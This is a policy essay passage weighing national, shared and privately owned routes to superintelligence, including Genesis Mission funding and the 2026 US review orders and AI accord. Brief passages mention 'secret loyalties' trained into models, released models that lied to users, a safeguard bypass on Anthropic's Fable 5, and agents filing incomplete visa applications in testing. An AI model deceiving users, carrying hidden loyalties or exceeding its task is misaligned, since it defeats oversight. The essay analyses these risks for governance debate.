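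The two governments might disagree about the risks as well. If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence would be easy to control, they would see the payoffs in the first table even if the Americans saw those in the second. China would then race whatever the United States did, and the best American response would be to race too. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China could instead prompt it to start racing.

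Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of war would be enough to enforce an agreement once leaders understood the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would agree to a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. They think threats of sabotage could push states towards inspections, which might gradually replace the threats.

### If nobody could control the result

The physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. On 20 November 2024, the day after the commission published its recommendation, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the race to AGI a "suicide race". He argued that an AI better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly, and that nobody knows how to predict or control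 such a system. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence instead. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* reports that he was more optimistic about governments and expected the United States and China to ensure safety standards.

Tegmark claims more scientific agreement than there is. He cites a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But people can sign such a warning without thinking that disaster is almost inevitable. Katzke and Futerman also describe experts as divided over how hard superintelligence would be to control.

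If he is right, trust matters much less than in either payoff table. A country that is sure to lose control of its AI gains nothing by racing, even if its rival races, so it can safely hold back without trusting anyone. It also has the strongest possible reason to stop the rival, by agreement or sabotage.

Tegmark's institute later organised an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. In September 2026, after several heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models, the institute urged people to press AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja chose the fully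 automated form of recursive self-improvement as a threshold for sabotage.

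## One project, several, or one shared between countries

A government that neither banned superintelligence nor raced to build it would still have to decide how many organisations could train frontier models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, examines whether the United States should allow only one such organisation. Its publisher, Forethought, is a nonprofit that studies how societies might handle the arrival of AGI.

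The note calls AGI development "centralised" when a single project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A government could centralise development by merging the companies or by closing all but the leader. Making several companies ask permission for each large training run would not count as centralisation under this definition, however strict the rules. "Western" in the note mostly means American, partly because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States.

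### Racing at home and with China

A single project would have no American competitor to beat, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it seems. Teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products where customers can tell the difference.

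The effect on the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. As in the 2013 race model, a leader that is far ahead can be more cautious, so going faster now could let the United States go slower later. If China is six months behind and pooling American chips brings progress forward by a year, as Berg and Ho estimated, the lead grows to 18 months. But if China merges its own companies in response and also gains a year, the lead is still six months, and both countries have a year less to prepare.

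Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably speed up in response to a merger. Its leaders would see the merger as a sign that the United States was serious about AGI, and they might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a larger lead, the United States might not be more cautious, because politicians who had set up a project to beat China would find it hard to justify pausing it.

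### What competitors prevent

Rival companies limit each other's power in ways a government would struggle to replace. Their engineers have the skill to notice when another developer is misusing its AI, and a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models. A single project could keep its best system and release only a weaker one, leaving courts, newspapers and opposition parties with worse tools for holding it to account.

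One reader objected that a monopoly would want to sell access to its models because it could charge so much. The authors replied that the monopoly could charge high prices for its weaker models and keep the strongest for itself.

A merger would also bring the developer closer to the government. A president can involve himself more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the country would lose an independent centre of power.

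Davidson and Hadshar worry most about a coup, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship. A small group might train "secret loyalties" into a model, so that it gave officials subtly slanted advice or obeyed a hidden command. With only one project, fewer independent experts could discover this. Davidson and Hadshar admit in a footnote that fierce competition poses a similar danger, because it gives company heads an excuse to skip the checks that would catch such tampering.

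Rules could make a single project less dangerous. The government could let many companies sell the project's models, require the project to reveal what its systems can do, and ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. But these rules probably would not last, because a state monopoly, unlike a competing company, can stop selling its best product without losing customers to a rival.

This is a good argument, but it also applies to some of their own remedies. They accept that one company might automate its research and pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer restrain it. To prevent this, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). A future government could drop those rules as easily as it could drop the limits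 on a state project.

### Guarding the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could probably get the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might even have more people who could leak secrets than several projects combined. In one hypothetical example, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000 because the government invests so much money.

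They conclude that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would also lead China to put more effort into stealing them. It would therefore do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China.

Several readers thought this underrated the danger of having many targets. One supposed that hackers had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they split their effort between three companies and had a 33% chance at each, their chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. To match the single project, each of three companies would have to cut its risk to about 21%, and each of five to about 13%. This assumes that the attacks are independent and that a theft from the weakest company does as much harm as one from the leader.

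Davidson and Hadshar replied that several companies need to be secure enough, but not necessarily as secure as one project. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at the fourth, and perhaps the fifth, of the security levels that RAND has defined for AI companies. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable states. But they said that they weren't security experts, and they gave no example of a government protecting several companies this well.

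Another reader argued that a model of a given ability should be equally tempting no matter who built it. The authors answered that a government merger would persuade Chinese leaders that AGI mattered and that the United States meant to dominate. The reader pointed out that this was a claim about how China would interpret the merger, so the authors changed "incentive" to "motivation" in their text.

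### A verdict against merging

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising AI development would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but they call this conclusion very uncertain. They also say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add four percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, merging is worthwhile when the first risk is 50%, because it removes ten points, but not when it is 10%, because it removes only two. The authors reply that even people who expect a much higher risk shouldn't assume that merging would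 reduce it, since a merger might intensify the race with China.

They could also be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if the government fails to regulate several companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond to a merger. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Both good versions need a competent government, and one that couldn't regulate five companies would probably run a single project badly too.

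They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also work with AI companies through contracts, as they do with weapons makers.

### More projects, more chances of a dangerous system

In the most developed objection, which doesn't depend on racing, each AGI project is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one is 5% with a single project and 23% with five. The objector thinks attacking is easier than defending, so a safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one gives little protection. The objector would rather draw once, inspect the result carefully,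 and use any safe system to improve safety research before drawing again.

One author replied that one good project among several might make the others safer. It could find a way to make AI safe and share it, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that schemes for power, or prove that careful development can be profitable, so that other companies could no longer call that impossible. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the safety problem, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it.

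The figure of 23% is probably too high, because frontier companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in those methods could affect all of them. But this similarity also weakens the reply, because it means that having five projects adds less to the chance that one will find a solution the others missed.

The objector also doubted that companies would share valuable research. In 2025, the objector became less hopeful that customers would reward safety, after several companies had released models that lied to users and customers had kept using them. The author agreed, and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

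That seems more useful than choosing between one and many. A second project provides the first independent check on power, but in the 2013 model it also adds most of the danger. So people who fear a dictatorship and people who fear a race disagree mainly about whether there should be a second project, and both have reasons to want fewer than six.

The author expects the balance to change as AI improves. For the next few years, one good project might help more than one bad project harms, but this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

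### Whether a merger would slow the work

Another reader thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important effect, that centralising would greatly slow progress. The reader's example was nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying different designs, but then most of the money went to one type of reactor, the tokamak, and progress nearly stopped. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets and computers to advance, so centralisation might have been a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

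The Manhattan Project doesn't settle whether merging American AI companies would speed up their work. It greatly expanded a small research effort, whereas a merger would reorganise companies that already spend enormous sums. A merged project would have more chips, but the best-managed company could no longer pull ahead. One reader listed the many small decisions involved, such as whom to hire, how to collect training data and which research to put first. The authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow the United States down than to speed it up.

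They had treated slowness as a disadvantage because it would reduce the lead over China, but it could be a benefit for someone worried about losing control of AI. One of them called that position reasonable but didn't want to slow the work through bureaucracy, which would also make safety researchers less effective. A deliberate pause would be more useful. Another reader thought a single project could arrange one more easily, because nobody would overtake it while its researchers studied a warning sign.

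### One project with nothing to sell

The discussion also produced a compromise. One project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could do further training only when this work required it, including to make AI agents that help with its research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products with them, sell access, and test them for particular uses.

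The project would have no customers, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. Companies would still compete to serve the public. Only one Western organisation could increase the compute used in pre-training, so Western companies would not race each other at that stage.

The division between stages may not hold, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. Companies could race each other at that stage if they did the reinforcement learning themselves, but leaving it to the project would give them less to add and the project more power. The project would also keep its own research agents, which could be more capable than anything on sale, and it could favour some companies when granting access. Davidson and Hadshar want more research on whether anyone could enforce the limits. As an alternative, they suggest keeping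 several developers but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### A project owned by several democracies

Sharing a project between governments is another way to keep any one of them from controlling it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a plan for such a project. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.

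The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out would make China more willing to join later. The plan would work as follows:

- The United States owns 52% of the shares and the other eight founders own 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules get 10% whether or not they join. Other members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%, but only countries can vote.
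- A simple majority makes most decisions, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what principles it must follow, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.
- The project hires one or more companies to develop its models and pays for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Members ban any other run above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves it.
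- Half of the computing takes place in the United States and half in other founding countries. All the founders have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them must agree to unlock the model.

The limit on other training runs would be about two and a half times the largest run known in mid-2025, based on Berg and Ho's figures. It would therefore stop companies from building new frontier models on their own. Countries that broke it would lose access to AI-related trade.

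The United States could block any major decision, but would need the support of five other founders to pass one. The requirement for two-thirds of the votes might restrain it much less. If companies bought the whole 23% of shares available to them, countries would hold only 77%, and the American stake could amount to 68% of the votes. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the need for five other founders would really restrain it.

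The technical safeguards have limits too. A data centre must decrypt a model's weights to run the model, so if the American government seized the machines, it might be able to copy the weights unless the chips prevented this. A kill switch could stop the machines, but the government would still have any copy it had made.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member would insist on safeguards against the others. A project with a monopoly could also pause for months at a critical stage. The United States might accept limits in return for money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. If it refused, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He admits such threats look very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He tentatively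 considers a coalition project the best feasible arrangement, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the power the project would still have.

### Satellites and particle physics

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the main precedent for this plan. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to develop a satellite system with other countries. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent.

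The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above 50%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

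The Americans got an agreement quickly by negotiating with a small group and promising to revise the terms later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited them to 40% of the votes and ended COMSAT's management role.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share control of an important technology even when it has a large lead, but it is weaker evidence that it would do so with AGI. Satellites helped the United States win influence in developing countries, which it could hardly have done while shutting everyone else out. Armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications, so sharing Intelsat gave away little military power. Members also had free access to its inventions and technical data, which an AGI project could not allow if it had to guard its methods. And Intelsat never stopped others from building satellites. The Soviet Union launched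 a small rival system in 1971, and domestic and regional networks followed.

Other proposals use CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, as a model. CERN shows that countries can jointly run a large scientific project, but its physicists don't have to stop one another from taking the results home. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international AI project with staff from many countries could keep out spies or match the speed of private companies. Such a project would also need a separate agreement to stop member countries from running national projects.

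### Shares for anyone in the world

Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 race model, would leave AGI development to private companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He thinks the present system is a rough version of this. There could be one company or several, and he takes no position on which is better.

Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% each. Companies could issue classes of shares with different voting rights, in his example 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The host government would regulate the companies and could ban a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

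Foreign investors would need reasons to trust that promise. A company could put some of its data centres abroad, or let other governments help control the ones at home. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run only if enough messages arrived. If nine countries held signing keys and the machines needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines.

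Bostrom prefers this to nationalisation partly because countries already have laws to protect shareholders, which rich and influential investors would want to defend. The project would also need much less public money. The company could decide not to build a dangerous model, or the government could forbid it, whereas in a state project the government alone would decide.

He also argues that worldwide ownership would be fairer. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude nearly everyone. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96. Worldwide share ownership, though also unequal, probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

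That comparison describes profits better than control. If founders held 1% of a company's shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers these voting rights only as an illustration. He wants both votes and profits spread widely, but founders may not want to give up control.

Foreign shareholding might reduce the pressure to race a little because, like a promise to share profits, it would give a country that came second some of the winner's gains. Bostrom accepts that China would still want its own AI for military reasons, especially if the US government could stop American companies from selling China their best models.

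Readers raised several objections to the plan:

- One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger from AI, and thought the plan would reward people who had made that danger worse. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but should be reluctant to confiscate money that people had made under existing rules.
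- Another pointed out that the public could not easily buy shares in the leading AI companies. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded in June 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not, so most people could own a small part of them only through other companies that had invested.
- A third doubted that foreigners could trust Chinese law to protect their shares. Bostrom agreed that this made the plan less likely to happen in China, but thought it would still be attractive if it did.
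- Someone also asked what would stop a company from using its AI to seize power. He answered that the government could watch for this, and that officials running a state project might attempt the same thing.

His answer on power is fair, since two independent institutions are harder to capture than one. But investors who would defend a company against nationalisation might also defend it against an expensive pause. Tooze made a similar point about the financial interests behind AI today. Spreading shares around the world would give more people a reason to oppose both nationalisation and a pause. If the US government bought shares, as some American proposals suggest, it would have the same conflict of interest.

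### The arrangements compared

In the table, "evidence" marks entries supported by a past or present case, and "argument" marks entries that rest on reasoning or a formal model. The historical cases provide more evidence about speed, theft and power than about safety, because satellite operators, for example, did not have to worry that a satellite would escape their control.

| Arrangement | Speed | Safety | Security against theft | Control over power |
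|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US project | Evidence: the Manhattan Project took about three years, but it did not merge large rivals | Argument: no race at home, but perhaps a worse one with China | Evidence: Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite heavy security | Evidence: most of Congress did not know what the bomb programme was |
| Several regulated companies | Evidence: rival companies have improved frontier models quickly | Argument: more racing, but more chances for someone to find a solution | Evidence: thieves have taken AI trade secrets from a company | Argument: rivals can expose each other's abuses |
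| One pre-training project, many sellers | Argument: more chips, but fewer competing ideas | Argument: no Western race in pre-training, but possibly one in later stages | Argument: fewer base models to guard, but many outside users | Argument: less power than a full monopoly, if the limits last |
| One project shared by democracies | Evidence: Intelsat took two years to set up and another five to cover the world | Argument: more room to pause, if members ban other projects | Argument: split weights make seizure harder, but more countries could leak | Evidence: America's allies had real influence in Intelsat, over a less powerful technology |
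| Private companies with worldwide shareholders | Evidence: private companies already build frontier models quickly | Argument: companies and governments can both stop a model, but investors may resist | Argument: much the same as for other companies, with added risk if data centres are spread abroad | Argument: companies and governments check each other, but founders may keep most votes |

These arrangements also differ in how easily a government could reverse them. It can merge several companies later, but officials who control the only frontier project would have little reason to break it up. That is a good reason to keep more than one project while the risks are so uncertain, unless AI starts improving too quickly for a government to merge the companies in time. Bostrom suggests starting with ordinary company law and adding treaties when countries are ready to sign them.

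## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has left frontier AI development to several private companies, but it also runs a programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Department of Energy in charge, which grew partly out of the bomb programme and still owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

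The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science. Its director, Darío Gil, said at the SuperComputing 26 conference that the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, and that he wants to double what the country gets for that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). That would take an improvement of about 7% a year. Gil and the laboratory directors on stage with him named no single result that would count as success. Economists might argue for years about whether research had become twice as productive, whereas the explosion Groves was aiming for would be easy to verify.

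### AI for science

The order describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the largest collection in the world. The Energy Department plans to connect them to supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories on one secure platform. An AI agent might propose a new alloy, simulate it on a supercomputer, have robots make and test a sample, and use the result to choose the next one. According to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the programme involves 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists, and its company partners include Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia.

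The government intends to train some of its own models for particular sciences, but it buys access to the most capable general-purpose models. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes how researchers on the platform pick a model, generate an access key and start work without arranging a separate purchase.

Gil complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI and forget that "it's AI for something". The product of a government AGI project would be the model, so the project would need to train frontier models and keep other countries from stealing them. The government would presumably own the result, as the Army owned the bomb, but under the Genesis Mission, research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them.

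The programme therefore does almost nothing to concentrate frontier AI development. It is also mostly public, although the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons is doing classified AI work as part of it. One of the official challenges is to design weapons components faster with AI agents, but this weapons work was secret long before it involved AI.

A later president who wanted an AGI project could start with the Energy Department's supercomputers, its cleared staff and its agreements with companies. The project would still lack the companies' model weights, methods and most of their researchers, so it would not yet be a frontier developer.

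### Money and milestones

The main sums as of late November 2026, listed below, come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* and, for the Defense Department, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies together | More than $5 billion | Commitments to the programme as a whole |
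| Defense Department, included above | More than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027 | Interests such as quantum computing and digital copies of physical systems |
| Companies and other industry partners | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other contributions |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | The Energy Department's AI and quantum office; both chambers of Congress rejected it |
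| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices |

Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of the $120 billion needed to match the bomb programme's peak share of US output. The companies' $2.5 billion is harder to assess because its value probably depends on how they price their own computing and models. Gil said that funding limited the programme and that it could not reach the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted it.

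The order required at least 20 scientific challenges. The Energy Department announced 26 in February 2026, and other agencies helped raise the total to 33. More than 5,000 teams applied for funding, and by November the department had started 297 projects. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to nuclear energy.

Trump had also told the Energy Secretary to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. At the programme's summit that year, the department played a recorded video after several delays. Some audience members were disappointed, while others were glad to see anything. Gil said his teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI but a huge amount of work remained.

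The Genesis Mission's first year has been mostly preparation. The Manhattan Project was also largely building sites a year after Groves took over, though Fermi had already run the first reactor. The Genesis Mission may still produce important discoveries, but its first year is no evidence that a government could develop frontier AI faster than the companies do.

### Government review before release

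The measures that affect frontier companies most directly have come from elsewhere in the government. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. White House officials considered requiring government approval for new models, and an early draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review each one. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would weaken the United States against China. According to several media reports, his former AI adviser David Sacks had personally told him he objected to the order.

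Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the first users outside the company and the government.
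3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. One purpose is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as authority for compulsory licences or permits. Contrary to some news reports, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

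Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another government power. It imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

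Anthropic disputed the danger. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's claim that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same software flaws. If so, the controls took the models away from Anthropic's customers while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested it. On 26 June officials let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models.

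Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). "Approve" is an odd word for a voluntary system. Companies negotiating over the June order could now see what might happen if the government was unhappy with a release.

OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request. It released the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave officials their details. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, chief executive Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials who choose the early users can reward their friends, because a business that gets a powerful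 model a month early has an advantage over its competitors.

The secrecy around the system makes such favouritism harder to notice. The White House announced in August that it had finished the detailed framework, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

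There is a good reason to classify the NSA's test, because attackers could learn from it which abilities matter most. But it's hard to see how publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would help an attacker. The June order leaves the training of frontier models entirely with the companies, but it gives the government some control over who gets a model first, under rules that the public can't read.

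### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

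- It will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as use, and keep them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside will check it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

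Unlike the June order, the first commitment applies while a company is still training a model, so in principle it covers models that nobody outside the company will ever use.

But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows that governments might later make the four steps law. It also names no common auditor or shared testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different checks.

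Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company should have set up its internal team, hired an outside auditor, and announced how it will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

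So the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. They can start by learning how each company works, but they will have little to measure it against. Each company will also presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The accounting industry had this problem in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor had approved its accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee auditors. AI auditors have no such board yet, and the deadlines don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

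### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other named members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

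The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, though its name suggests something like the Space Force. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. At its first meeting, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

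El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no mention in the early announcements of a budget or of any power for the group to enforce the accord. But its members have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving customers. The group could therefore matter by getting these agencies to act together.

Clayton has described the task force's purpose in two rather different ways. He has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with much of the harm. But he said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that Americans want the government to police AI, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. His example was Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications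 to the State Department during testing. The task force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents.

Compulsory reporting would be the first part of this system to give officials a right to know what goes wrong inside a company. The rule would be modest, but Trump might still oppose it. He has ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some company heads have asked for it, and the task force's charter warns against overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

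Clayton often compares AI with aviation and finance, where he says the government has promoted an industry and its safety at the same time. Both comparisons support stronger rules than the accord contains. An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft that regulators have not certified, and a listed company can't skip its audit.

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI and can coordinate prosecutions. It focuses mainly on foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and on protecting American technology. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. The National Law Review (2026) expects this to slow investigations, and notes that it gives defence lawyers another office to approach. That could benefit companies as well as criminals.

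### Should the government own the companies?

None of these measures gives the government a share in an AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake, and Trump has talked about equity stakes too. Two deals from 2025 show how different such stakes can be. In August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, but it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In June, as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, it took a single "golden share" that carries no claim on the profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

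A 50% stake would be much larger than either. Supporters usually argue that the public should share in AI companies' profits because the companies built their products on public research and on text that millions of people wrote, especially if AI takes people's jobs. Buying half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion. The government could instead make the company issue new shares to the public. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who owned 10% would be left with 5%. Investors would fight this in court, since the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

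A tax on very large profits could share the gains without making the government an owner. It would also reduce the conflict of interest that comes with owning shares, because the Treasury would have much less to lose if one company's share price fell.

On the other hand, public ownership of half of every leading company might slightly reduce the pressure to race. If the public owned equal shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain nothing when one simply took customers from the other. The effect would depend on the government's voting rights. With exactly half of the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority but could not force one through. The companies would also become less independent of the government, and Davidson and Hadshar value rival companies because they can expose government abuses.

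Full nationalisation would settle who controls superintelligence. Its supporters can argue, as Aschenbrenner did about security and the chain of command, that private companies are not fit to handle technology that could decide wars. They can add that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Opponents can reply that a president with sole control of superintelligence might become much harder to remove.

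The law is another obstacle. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. A president might find a statute that covers AI companies, but a permanent takeover would almost certainly need a new law. Even then, researchers could resign and take much of their knowledge with them, leaving the government with data centres and model weights that would soon be out of date.

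Sacks takes the opposite view of the industry. In November 2025 he ruled out a federal bailout for AI because the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. By this argument, competition protects the country from the failure of any one company, and it would lose that protection if it relied on a single state laboratory. This is a good answer to the fear that a company will go bankrupt, but it doesn't address the fear that one will build something it can't control.

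The export controls of June 2026 weaken one argument for public ownership. The Commerce Department cut off users around the world from two Anthropic models without owning any shares in the company. But the department acted because Amazon had found a problem, and only after the models were on sale. To stop a dangerous training run, or the use of a model inside a company, officials would first need to know about it. Inspectors with a legal right to enter could tell them, and would cost far less than buying half the industry.

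### What the elections change

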